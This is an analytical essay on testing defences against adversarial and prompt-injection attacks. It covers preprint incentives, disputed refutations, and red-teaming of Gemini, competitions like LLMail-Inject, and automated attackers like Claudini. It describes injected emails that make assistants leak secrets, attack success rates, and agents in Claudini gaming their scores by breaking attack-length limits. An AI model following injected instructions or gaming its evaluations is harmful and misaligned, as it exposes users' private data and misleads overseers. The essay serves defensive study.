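Outsiders can still expose a weak test after reviewers have missed it. Many security researchers see this as the normal way to make progress, with one team publishing a defence, another breaking it, and the next design avoiding the mistake. Preprints speed this up because neither team has to wait for a conference. But they also spread the original claim faster, and a refutation achieves little if it isn't read by the people who rely on that claim.

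### Attack and repair

Attackers often present a break as a step towards better defences. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), for example, tests a defence that transforms an image in several ways and combines the resulting predictions. Adaptive attacks showed that the defence was less robust than expected, and controlled experiments compared the transformations to explain its remaining robustness. The paper ends by calling for continued work on defences in an "arms race" between attackers and defenders.

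Cryptographers also publish a new cipher and let others attack it for years before anyone depends on it, so a cipher that fails early does little harm. Machine learning defences usually get no such waiting period, and other researchers start citing them and building on them as soon as they appear.

Attack and repair also works only if later designs avoid earlier mistakes. This has happened with adversarial training, which researchers have refined and whose scores have risen, but not with many other designs. Attackers found obfuscated gradients in defences from 2018 and 2020, and in a 2024 defence described below.

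A repair can also be too narrow, stopping only the published attack. Sabre's developers twice sent new code after Carlini broke their defence, and each time he broke it again with another one-line change. Once a team designs a defence with a published attack in mind, that attack becomes a static test, so the team has to look for a new attack on the repaired version. This takes as much skill as the original test did.

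### How soon a correction appears

Athalye and colleagues posted their attacks on the ICLR 2018 defences on 1 February 2018, days after the conference announced its accepted papers and about three months before it met. They could work this quickly because ICLR makes submissions public during review, before it decides which to accept. Nasr and colleagues released their attacks on language model defences in October 2025, ten months before USENIX Security 2026, the conference that accepted their paper.

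Those ten months matter if people are using the defence. Suppose a paper gets ten citations a month for two years, and an attacker breaks the defence after three months. If the attacker posts a preprint at once, 210 of the 240 citing papers appear after the refutation and could take it into account, compared with 110 if the attacker waits ten months for a conference. The real benefit is smaller, because some later authors will not know about the refutation.

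### What preprints reward

Preprints give authors a reason to publish before they have finished testing. The date on a preprint establishes who had an idea first, so a team that spends two more months attacking its own defence risks losing credit to a faster team. A preprint can also collect citations without passing review.

In the payoff model described earlier, a rejected paper was worth nothing to its authors. Suppose instead that a rejected paper still brings them 40% of the value of an accepted one, because people read and cite the preprint. With the other numbers unchanged, light testing now pays

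(1 − *q*)*V* + 0.4*qV* − *prL* = 0.7 + 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.73

compared with 0.61 before. Even if reviewers rejected every lightly tested paper, light testing would still pay 0.31 and thorough testing nothing. Rejection alone could therefore no longer make thorough testing the better choice.

But preprints also give attackers earlier access. If that access raised the chance of a public refutation from 20% to about 47%, the added risk would cancel the authors' gain from 0.61 to 0.73. Whether preprints encourage weak testing overall therefore depends on how many defences outsiders attack, and they may never attack an obscure one.

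Authors can also change a preprint after people have read it. arXiv keeps the old versions and their dates, so the change is public, but the usual link opens the newest version and nobody alerts those who cited an earlier one. A reader who remembers a robust accuracy of 60% may not notice that the paper now reports 20%. Preprints are still better in this respect than conference papers, which may never change.

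### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has tightened its rules since 2025 because it receives too many papers, many of them written with AI. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. These figures cover every subject, so they do not show how many more defence papers there are.

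arXiv introduced four restrictions within a year:

- In October 2025 it began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review before their authors post them, as it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). Ordinary research papers are exempt, according to The Decoder.
- Since 21 January 2026, people posting for the first time have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Jones (2026) reports.
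- In May 2026, the chair of its computer science section announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that these authors must afterwards get each paper through peer review before posting it, and that they can appeal. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026).
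- On 1 October 2026 it limited how often anyone can submit. Gooding (2026) gives the limit as two papers a month. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

None of these rules requires anyone to check a robustness claim. A moderator can prove within minutes that a reference is invented, but proving that an attack is weak usually requires building a stronger one. The limit on submissions may discourage a few hurried papers, but a team can still post a paper with one defence and one weak test.

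The rules could also slow down some critics. An attack paper with new experiments counts as ordinary research, but a critique that only explains why a published graph is impossible might count as a position paper, which would have to pass peer review first. An outsider who has never posted on arXiv would need to find an endorser. The cap could delay a specialist who breaks several defences in one month, unless they combine the attacks in one paper.

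### What happens to a broken defence

A conference paper usually stays unchanged after someone refutes it. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove an accepted paper and no way for others to attach a correction. Journals can publish a correction or force a retraction, but machine learning researchers prefer conferences because they are faster and more visible.

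Retraction would often be the wrong remedy. If a team honestly reported 60% robust accuracy against a weak attack, the number is correct for that attack and the idea may still be useful. If a stronger attack later reduces the accuracy to 5%, readers need to know, and they could learn this from a note on the paper's web page.

Without such a note, people can go on using a result for years. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The paper has almost 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments around the internet. In another case, an OpenAI paper on training language models presented a formula as exact, but later work showed that it was an upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who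 has checked how this affects the studies that used the formula.

Neither example is about a defence, and later authors may cite a broken defence as a warning. To find out, someone would have to read the citing papers and record whether each one mentions the break, uses the defence anyway or compares a new method with the defence's original score. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 would suit such a study, because the breaks were published together and there are now several years of citing papers. If most later papers that rely on a defence's score do not mention the break, then publishing attack papers faster will not be enough to correct the record.

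### A disputed prize paper

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), which won a prize at ICML that year, claimed that condensing a dataset protects privacy. Condensation compresses a large training set into a small set of synthetic examples, and its original purpose was to make training faster. Dong and colleagues said that condensation reduced the attacker's advantage to zero in their experiments.

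Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found a mistake in the main comparison. Dong and colleagues had compared condensation with a naive method that trains on a random 1% of the private records and ignores the rest. They measured how much better than chance an attacker could tell whether a record was in the private dataset:

advantage = 2 × (success rate − 50%)

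An attacker who guesses has an advantage of 0%, and one who is always right has 100%. Dong and colleagues reported an advantage of about 1% against condensation and 92.8% against the naive method, but they tested condensation on the whole collection and the naive method on only its training records plus an equal number of other records.

Suppose, for example, that a collection has 50,000 records, half of them in the private dataset, and the naive method trains on 500 of that half. An attacker recognises those 500 but knows nothing about the rest, so they guess that the rest are not in the private dataset. They are right about the 500 and about the 25,000 records that really are outside the private dataset, which gives a success rate of 51% and an advantage of 2% over the whole collection. If the test includes only the 500 training records and 500 unused ones, the same attacker can tell them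 apart perfectly and has an advantage of 100%.

When Carlini, Feldman and Nasr tested the naive method on the whole collection, the advantage was 1.6%, compared with 1.06% (±1.2 points) for condensation, so the difference was not significant. Dong and colleagues had mentioned that they varied the attack setting "a little bit", and a careful reviewer could have asked about it.

The critics also compared condensation with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. In the table, ε measures the privacy guarantee, and lower is stronger.

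| Method | Accuracy | ε | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 59% | No guarantee | 1.06% ± 1.2 |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8% ± 0.8 |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | Over 5,000 | 3.0% ± 1.0 |
| DP-SGD, published in 2020 | 64% | 2 | Below 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, published in 2022 | 66% | 2 | Below 0.8% |

The two models that the critics trained did slightly worse than condensation against the attack, though the critics put the difference within the margin of error. The two published models are better evidence against the paper because they were more accurate than condensation, leaked no more in the test and came with a meaningful guarantee.

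The critics also tested a worst case. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image of a particular class and the other with two images of that class. After condensation and training, an attacker could tell every time which version the model came from. A strong differential privacy guarantee would have prevented this.

Dong and colleagues had also offered a proof, for a simplified version of condensation. In that version, each synthetic example *s* comes from a starting example *s*′ by the rule

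*s* = *s*′ − (average of the starting examples) + (average of the private records)

If the starting examples are a random sample of the private records, the two averages almost cancel and the "synthetic" example is nearly identical to a real private record. To prove privacy, Dong and colleagues assumed that training picks a model with probability proportional to exp(−total loss). Picking a model this way is a well-known method of achieving differential privacy when the loss has a limited range, so the assumption provides privacy even without condensation.

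The flaw in the proof does not show that condensation leaks in practice, since the real method is more complicated than the simplified one. The corrected comparison is more damaging because it removes the main evidence for a privacy benefit. But the original paper won a prize at a leading conference, while the critique was posted as a preprint. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that authors can exploit this kind of difference by ignoring an unreviewed critique until people lose interest.

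### A refutation with a mistake

Critics make mistakes as well. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that gives an image classifier several copies of the same picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It then combines predictions from different layers of the network, because the two researchers had noticed that when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the inner layers often still classify it as a dog.

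Averaging the layers' predictions would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly. If two layers score "dog" 3 and "car" 1, and a fooled third layer scores "dog" 0 and "car" 20, the averages are 2 for "dog" and 7.3 for "car", so "car" wins. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives "dog" 0 and "car" −2 in the first two layers, and "dog" −20 and "car" 0 in the third. They then subtract each label's highest remaining score, which changes nothing here because both are 0, and take a middle value for each label. The median is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

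They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 labels. They tested with AutoAttack and used no adversarial training, and the CIFAR-100 score was 5 points above the best dedicated method. But the defence adds random noise, and RobustBench excludes classifiers that use randomness, so the comparison with its leaderboard was weak evidence from the start.

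Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) posted an attack, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, on 22 November. (Gradient masking is another name for obfuscated gradients.) They reported that robust accuracy fell almost to zero, but their code had a bug, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which could change every pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the usual limit. But the code measured the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image.

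The changes therefore accumulated over the rounds. Fort measured a total change of about 8 steps after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds the total could reach 160, more than enough to turn every picture into the same grey square. Because the attack exceeded the limit, the accuracy measured under it could fall below the true robust accuracy. Printing the largest change would have revealed the problem with one extra line of code.

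Fort found the bug by trying to reproduce the attack with his own code and then reading the attackers' code. The first author agreed with him by email on 10 December 2024, 18 days after posting the paper, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, apologised publicly two days later. Preprints helped spread a wrong result, but they also let people correct it within three weeks. If the attackers had waited for a conference, Fort might not have seen their code for months.

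The revised attack still cut robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues kept their conclusion that the defence is not robust. They added that researchers need to test attacks as well as defences. Fort replied that they had attacked a demonstration version. Again testing his own method, he reported a "preliminary" accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version under his own correctly limited attack. If the true figure is close to 20%, the defence has lost more than half of the robustness he first claimed.

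Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images, one of a house and one of the sea, that had fooled the classifier. When people chose from a short list of labels, they agreed with the classifier that the images showed a road and a mountain. If an altered image really looks like a mountain, counting that answer as an error is unfair. But two selected images and a short list of labels do not show how often this happens, so they cannot explain much of the drop in accuracy.

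Schaeffer and colleagues use this case as a warning that refutations can be wrong, but they describe it inaccurately. They say the attackers discovered the errors themselves, whereas Fort gives a detailed account of how he found the bug and told the attackers. They also leave out that the defence still lost most of its accuracy in the corrected test.

The attackers included Carlini and Tramèr, who had already broken many defences. Like the developers of a defence, attackers have less reason to look for mistakes when they get the result they hoped for. If a conference rewarded refutations more, it would attract more attackers, and some would probably stop checking their results too early.

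### A conference track for refutations

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each set up a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewers and rules, probably starting with a trial. A paper in this track could show that a result fails when others repeat the experiment, or it could accept the result and challenge an unrealistic assumption or a misleading conclusion. The second kind suits attacks on defences, because the reported number is often reproducible and only the claim of robustness is wrong.

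Reviewers would judge four things:

- The critique should be correct, with evidence that others can check.
- It should concern the paper's main claims, methods or assumptions, and not minor details.
- It should improve people's understanding and criticise the research, not the researchers.
- It should matter to the field, which depends partly on how influential the original paper is.

The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper, much as a journal links a correction. Reviewers could check whether the original authors knew about the objections and had a fair chance to respond. Those authors would probably also take part in the review. Keeping everyone anonymous might be impossible, since a critic may need to cite public exchanges with the authors.

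Conferences already accept some critical papers. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a 2021 paper that re-evaluated over 16 prominent publications on reinforcement learning, some of them by then six years old. It concluded that many of the methods were not the improvements their authors had claimed, and it won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues say that less spectacular critiques face indifferent reviewers, or reviewers with ties to the criticised work. They admit relying heavily on anecdotes, so it is uncertain how often good refutations get rejected.

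Critics can also comment publicly on ICLR submissions, but few people see the comments. Schaeffer once argued in a comment that a submission had deliberately left out contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, rejected the submission, but someone more senior overruled them and the conference selected the paper for special attention. Schaeffer was a party to this dispute. A formal track would at least have required independent reviewers to assess his evidence.

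One objection is that the track would encourage petty or hostile papers. The four criteria should exclude most of these, but the last criterion would also exclude many sound attacks on obscure defences, so only the most influential papers would get official corrections while the rest kept their original scores. A short technical note, linked to the original paper and reviewed only for correctness, would be a better way to publish the excluded attacks.

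Wrong refutations are a harder problem. The bug in the attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence was in the code, which conference reviewers seldom run, and the defence's own author found it. The original authors' right to respond may therefore be the most useful safeguard in the proposal. They know the system and have a strong reason to check the attack, but they also have a reason to delay, as Carlini found with Sabre. A conference should give them the attack code and a deadline, and let reviewers decide without their consent.

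Schaeffer and colleagues also want the track to accept authors' critiques of their own earlier work, so a team that breaks its published defence could get another paper from it. A team that breaks its defence before publishing would gain nothing from the track, because there would be no published claim to correct. In an extreme case, authors could publish a lightly tested defence and then refute it themselves. Reviewers could discourage this by asking why the authors had not tried the attack the first time.

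NeurIPS moved part of the way towards this idea in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the conference is trying out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an existing programme for studies that repeat published work, as an official track. It differs from the proposal in several ways:

| | Proposed refutation track | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|---|
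| Subject | Errors, bad assumptions and misleading conclusions | Whether published results can be repeated or extended, including successful repeats |
| Papers it covers | Influential machine learning papers | Papers from leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025 |
| Review | By the conference, with special criteria | By the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, followed by a light check |
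| Place of publication | The conference track | The journal, with a presentation at NeurIPS |
| Link to the original paper | Yes | None mentioned in the call |
| Original authors' reply | Yes | None mentioned in the call |

The NeurIPS track may make such work more respectable, because it is presented alongside other conference papers. But the track's date limit excludes critiques of *Privacy for Free* (2022) and Sabre (2024), and Sabre also appeared at a security conference. An attack on a newer defence could qualify as a study of whether the defence's claim holds more generally, if reproducibility is the paper's main subject. That condition may be awkward to meet for an attacker who can reproduce the original score exactly and shows that it is misleading.

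## Who should attack a new defence: its authors, paid outsiders or machines

Serious attacks on a defence usually come after publication, when other researchers may already rely on it. Whether anyone attacks it earlier, and how hard they try, depends on who is given the job.

| Who attacks | What it costs | Skill | Reason to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | Their own time, often just before a deadline | Know the design best, but may share its blind spots | Weak, because a successful attack can cost them the paper |
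| Independent academics | Time to rebuild the defence, and computing | High among specialists | A publication, though rarely for breaking one defence |
| The company that runs the system | Staff and computing | High, with full access | Strong while customers depend on the system |
| Entrants in competitions and bounties | Prizes and the organisers' time | Very uneven | Money, recognition and enjoyment |
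| Automated attackers | Sometimes only a few dollars | Good at known kinds of attack | Depends on who runs them |

### Authors and independent researchers

Authors can start attacking their own defence at once because they already have working code and know which part of the design matters. But they also decide when to stop, which creates a conflict of interest. Two teams could reduce this conflict by exchanging defences before submission, although each would be spending time on a rival's paper and might attack it gently in the hope of the same treatment.

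A company has to balance security against usefulness, and a safety startup may be selling the defence being tested. Independent academics don't have these conflicts, because they lose nothing when the defence fails. Schwinn and colleagues compare them to "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws so that someone can fix them.

A researcher may also gain little from breaking a single defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics don't usually count this as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen defences and identify a new kind of failure. A flawed defence may therefore go unbroken until somebody has collected enough others for a paper.

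In May 2024, after breaking Sabre, Carlini tried to recruit more attackers by offering to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence against adversarial examples at one of four leading security conferences and sent him the attack before he posted his own. He had already broken over 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones, and was surprised that dozens of people weren't racing to attack every defence a top conference accepted. He left out machine learning conferences because they accept too many such papers. He also asked people not to rush, and said he would probably still pay if a good attack came after his.

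A dinner is a small reward for days of work, but a student may value recognition from a well-known attacker more than the meal. Under the offer, someone who breaks a single defence gets some credit, which conferences rarely give.

### The forecast that outside testing would become rare

By February 2025, outsiders had broken more than 50 defences from leading machine learning conferences. But Schwinn and colleagues predicted that month that many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive to do the same for language model defences.

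Outsiders have nevertheless kept attacking defences. Zhan and colleagues attacked eight, Nasr and colleagues twelve, and Derya and Sunar one. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tests one. *Claudini* (2026) includes an attack on Meta SecAlign. That makes 33 tests in under two years, although some defences appear more than once.

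The forecast overestimated the cost of at least some attacks. Google researchers spent less than $10 creating a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini model. Schwinn and colleagues may have been more accurate about who would have the resources. Six of the first ten people named on the paper by Nasr and colleagues also co-wrote Google's report on Gemini, so the largest of these re-evaluations relied heavily on people with experience at a major developer. Universities are still involved, however. The *Claudini* team came from research institutes in Tübingen, Imperial College London and MATS, a research training programme.

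Even 33 tests may be few compared with the number of new defences, which *AutoDojo* describes as large and fast-growing. Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more. To judge this argument properly, they would need to count the published defences that no outsider has attacked.

### Companies that attack their own products

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own Gemini models to find out where they need protection. In the paper's example, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that an attacker wrote. The attacker wants Gemini to send out private information from earlier in the conversation.

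For each set-up, the team created 2,000 artificial conversations containing invented secrets, such as passport numbers. An automated attack uses some of the conversations to develop one message, which is then tested on others. The attack succeeds only if Gemini issues a working command that would send the correct secret to the attacker. A program can check this exactly, so the score does not depend on judging whether an answer was harmful.

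Shi and colleagues found that at least one of three attacks worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of the test conversations in every set-up. They then added eight defences, one at a time, and compared attacks prepared on the undefended model with attacks adapted to each defence. The adapted attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. The original attack did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the search misleading feedback, much as obfuscated gradients do. A tester who ran only the adapted attacks would have overestimated robustness in those eight cases.

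Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. When the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The results of new attacks on Gemini 2.5 were much less reassuring. The table shows success rates for Gemini 2.0 and then 2.5.

| Attack | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which rewrites promising messages | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
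| Actor-Critic, in which one model suggests messages and another improves them | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have drawn the wrong conclusion. They also report an average reduction in attack success of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six comparisons. But a real attacker would choose the best attack, and the best attack's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar, which Google had left out of training to test whether the protection carried over.

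When the team added a written warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell to 6.2%. Such a warning could also stop users from sharing their details with someone they trust.

The Gemini report is fairly credible evidence of weakness, because a company is unlikely to publish a 94.6% failure rate to make its product look good. It is less useful as evidence of safety, because Google chose which results to publish and outsiders can't check the researchers' claim that the two functions in the report are representative of many others. The tests also exclude the finished product's extra protections, which could make real attacks harder.

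### Competitions and bounties

In a competition, organisers keep a defence unchanged, let anyone attack it and reward those who succeed. A bounty is similar, but usually stays open and pays for each new flaw. Attackers can earn something without getting a paper accepted, and the organisers don't need to know beforehand who will be good at attacking.

The InstaHide Challenge was a competition of this kind, held when most of this research concerned images. After Carlini and his colleagues solved it, the two sides agreed that the attack had worked but still disagreed about how much this mattered.

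*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger competition, run in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send a message that its user had not requested. They knew how the defences worked and got feedback on every attempt, but could not read the assistant's replies. The 839 entrants made 461,640 attempts. Cash prizes went to those who solved harder set-ups or solved them early.

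Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. That makes the defences sound strong, but many teams eventually got through:

| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text filter | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity | 44% | 159 |
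| A language model that looks for injections | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | Not given |

The middle column covers teams that attempted the most complex task with GPT-4o-mini, while the last column is an average over every task and both models in the first phase. The figures can't be combined into a cost per defence, but they show that most teams can still get past a filter that stops nearly every attempt. Microsoft researchers helped run the competition, but their company's filter did worst, so there is no sign that they designed the test to favour it.

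*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Attacks had to make an AI agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most were ordinary commercial or open models, so the competition mainly tested models rather than defences, although it included Meta SecAlign.

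The prize money comes to about $4.60 per successful attack, or $86 per entrant, so most people are unlikely to have entered for the money alone. In the LLMail-Inject competition, prizewinners were also credited as co-authors of the paper, which doesn't normally happen with a bounty.

Organisers can also pay specialists for their time. This suits a defence that will probably hold, since the specialists get paid even if they fail to break it. But if the authors hire them, specialists who want more work have a reason to go easy on the defence. A conference or research funder could avoid this by choosing and paying the specialists itself.

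### What an unclaimed prize shows

In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Entrants made another 90,916 attempts over five weeks. None beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences ran together.

This is better evidence than a test with old attacks, because motivated people knew about the defences and could adapt. But it is evidence only about those people, with the access and time they had. If their attempts had been spread evenly over the 24 set-ups, each set-up would have had about 3,800. Even if 3,800 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

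Entrants may also have skipped a hard target. Someone who expects to spend 40 hours on an attack, values their time at $50 an hour and sees a 10% chance of success needs a prize of $20,000 to break even. If the prize is smaller, entrants may not have tried very hard. Organisers should publish how many people attempted each target, how long they spent and whether anyone won.

A defence can also win by blocking too many harmless messages. The organisers set each filter to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of them. If three filters each flagged 5% and made their mistakes independently, together they would flag about 14%. Few users would accept an email assistant that withheld one in seven ordinary messages, even if it were secure.

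Competition results can go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed successful emails against newer models that were not in the contest. The attacks worked 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, where attacks from earlier benchmarks had worked less than 5% of the time. The collection was therefore a harder test than those benchmarks, but it is now public, so future developers can train on it. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter for this reason. In their contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and entrants showed no sign of running out of ideas when it ended.

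### Automated attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defences for image classifiers without human help. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it can alter the images, within the usual limits, so that the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidier versions that Carlini and a colleague wrote earlier as exercises for a self-study course.

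The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). The best agent on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of the 24 (75%). An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The paper gives inconsistent counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published code, but they imply a cost of about $3 to $4 per broken defence.

Many failures had more to do with software than with security. The Claude 3.7 agent could not get 20 of the 51 defences running in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library. Carlini and colleagues had already spent hours trying to run each candidate, and could reproduce only 46 of 211 papers. The dollar figures exclude this work, which may well be the most expensive part. The agents date from early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

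More recent tests on language models include *AutoDojo*, which automatically adapts its attacks to each defence. Five of the ten defences it tested had kept a static attack's success rate close to zero on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of these five. The exception was Progent, which controls an agent's actions instead of relying on the model to ignore injected instructions.

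*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also supports Progent. In an independent test on an openly available model, the attack success rate stayed low, falling from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attack adapted. The paper calls these results preliminary and gives a sample size of three. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the original attack, so the lower figure probably reflects chance or a weak adaptation.

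In *Claudini*, AI agents write the attack software. They start with more than 30 published methods, change the code, test it and use the results to plan the next version. Against an OpenAI filter meant to catch dangerous requests, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Against the large version of Meta SecAlign, new methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods on other models, without trying to break SecAlign.

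*Claudini* does not give a cost in dollars. Each attack on the OpenAI filter used up to 3 × 10^17 computing operations, which would take about 17 minutes on a processor that completes 3 × 10^14 a second. Developing the methods took two runs of 100 experiments. All the attacks required white-box access.

Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting published ideas. Agents that started with only one older method did much worse, even with internet access. Automated attackers may therefore be good at catching familiar mistakes but miss flaws that take a new idea to find. Testing would still need people who invent attacks, partly because the agents build on their work.

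### If serious attacks become cheap

*Claudini* proposes that attacks by such agents become the minimum test for any new defence. If running one takes an afternoon and a few dollars, authors can no longer say they had no time. But they would still have little reason to publish a bad result. In the payoff model, thorough testing is worth 0.1 to authors even if it is free, compared with 0.61 for light testing.

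Authors have less reason to test lightly if conferences run the attack. Suppose the attack breaks nine in ten of the defences that don't work, and reviewers reject only the defences it breaks. Light testing is then worth about 0.1, the same as serious testing, so authors gain nothing by choosing it. At *AutoAdvExBench*'s highest price, attacking 100 submissions once would cost $374. Getting the code to run would cost far more, so conferences would have to require authors to submit defences in a form that a program can use.

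Reviewers would also need to know how often the tool misses a flaw. If one new defence in ten is sound and the tool breaks only 21% of the others, passing raises the chance that a defence is sound from 10% to 12%. Reviewers could use an agent as weak as the best one from early 2025 to justify rejecting some papers, but a pass would not justify trusting a defence.

Authors who run the test themselves can still choose what to report. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, says it tried *AutoDojo* with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash but left the results out of its reported stress tests because they were little better than those of the original attacks. It also warns that other attacks might work better, and there is no sign that it hid an unfavourable score. But readers have no figure to compare with other defences. Reviewers could ask for every automated result, including those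 that authors consider uninformative.

Once acceptance depends on passing the test, authors will also tune their defences to it, as they can with AutoAttack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, old software protected a defence as effectively as good security, so a conference that counted every failed attack as a pass would reward code that is hard to run. A useless defence can also pass by luck. If a tool breaks it in 80% of runs, a team that tries ten versions has an 89% chance of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent.

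Automated attackers can also game their own scores. When one agent in the *Claudini* experiments ran out of real improvements, it broke the limit on attack length and searched for lucky starting points. Its practice score improved, but it did no better on new cases. Within eight attempts, another agent found a shortcut that improved its score without producing a better method. A conference would need to confirm that each successful attack stayed within the threat model, or it might reject sound defences.

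Authors would find it harder to tune a defence to the test if conferences ran the test several times after the deadline, with a newer attacker than the authors had been able to use. Conferences could also pay experienced people to attack a random sample of the defences that pass, to check that passing is still evidence of a strong defence.
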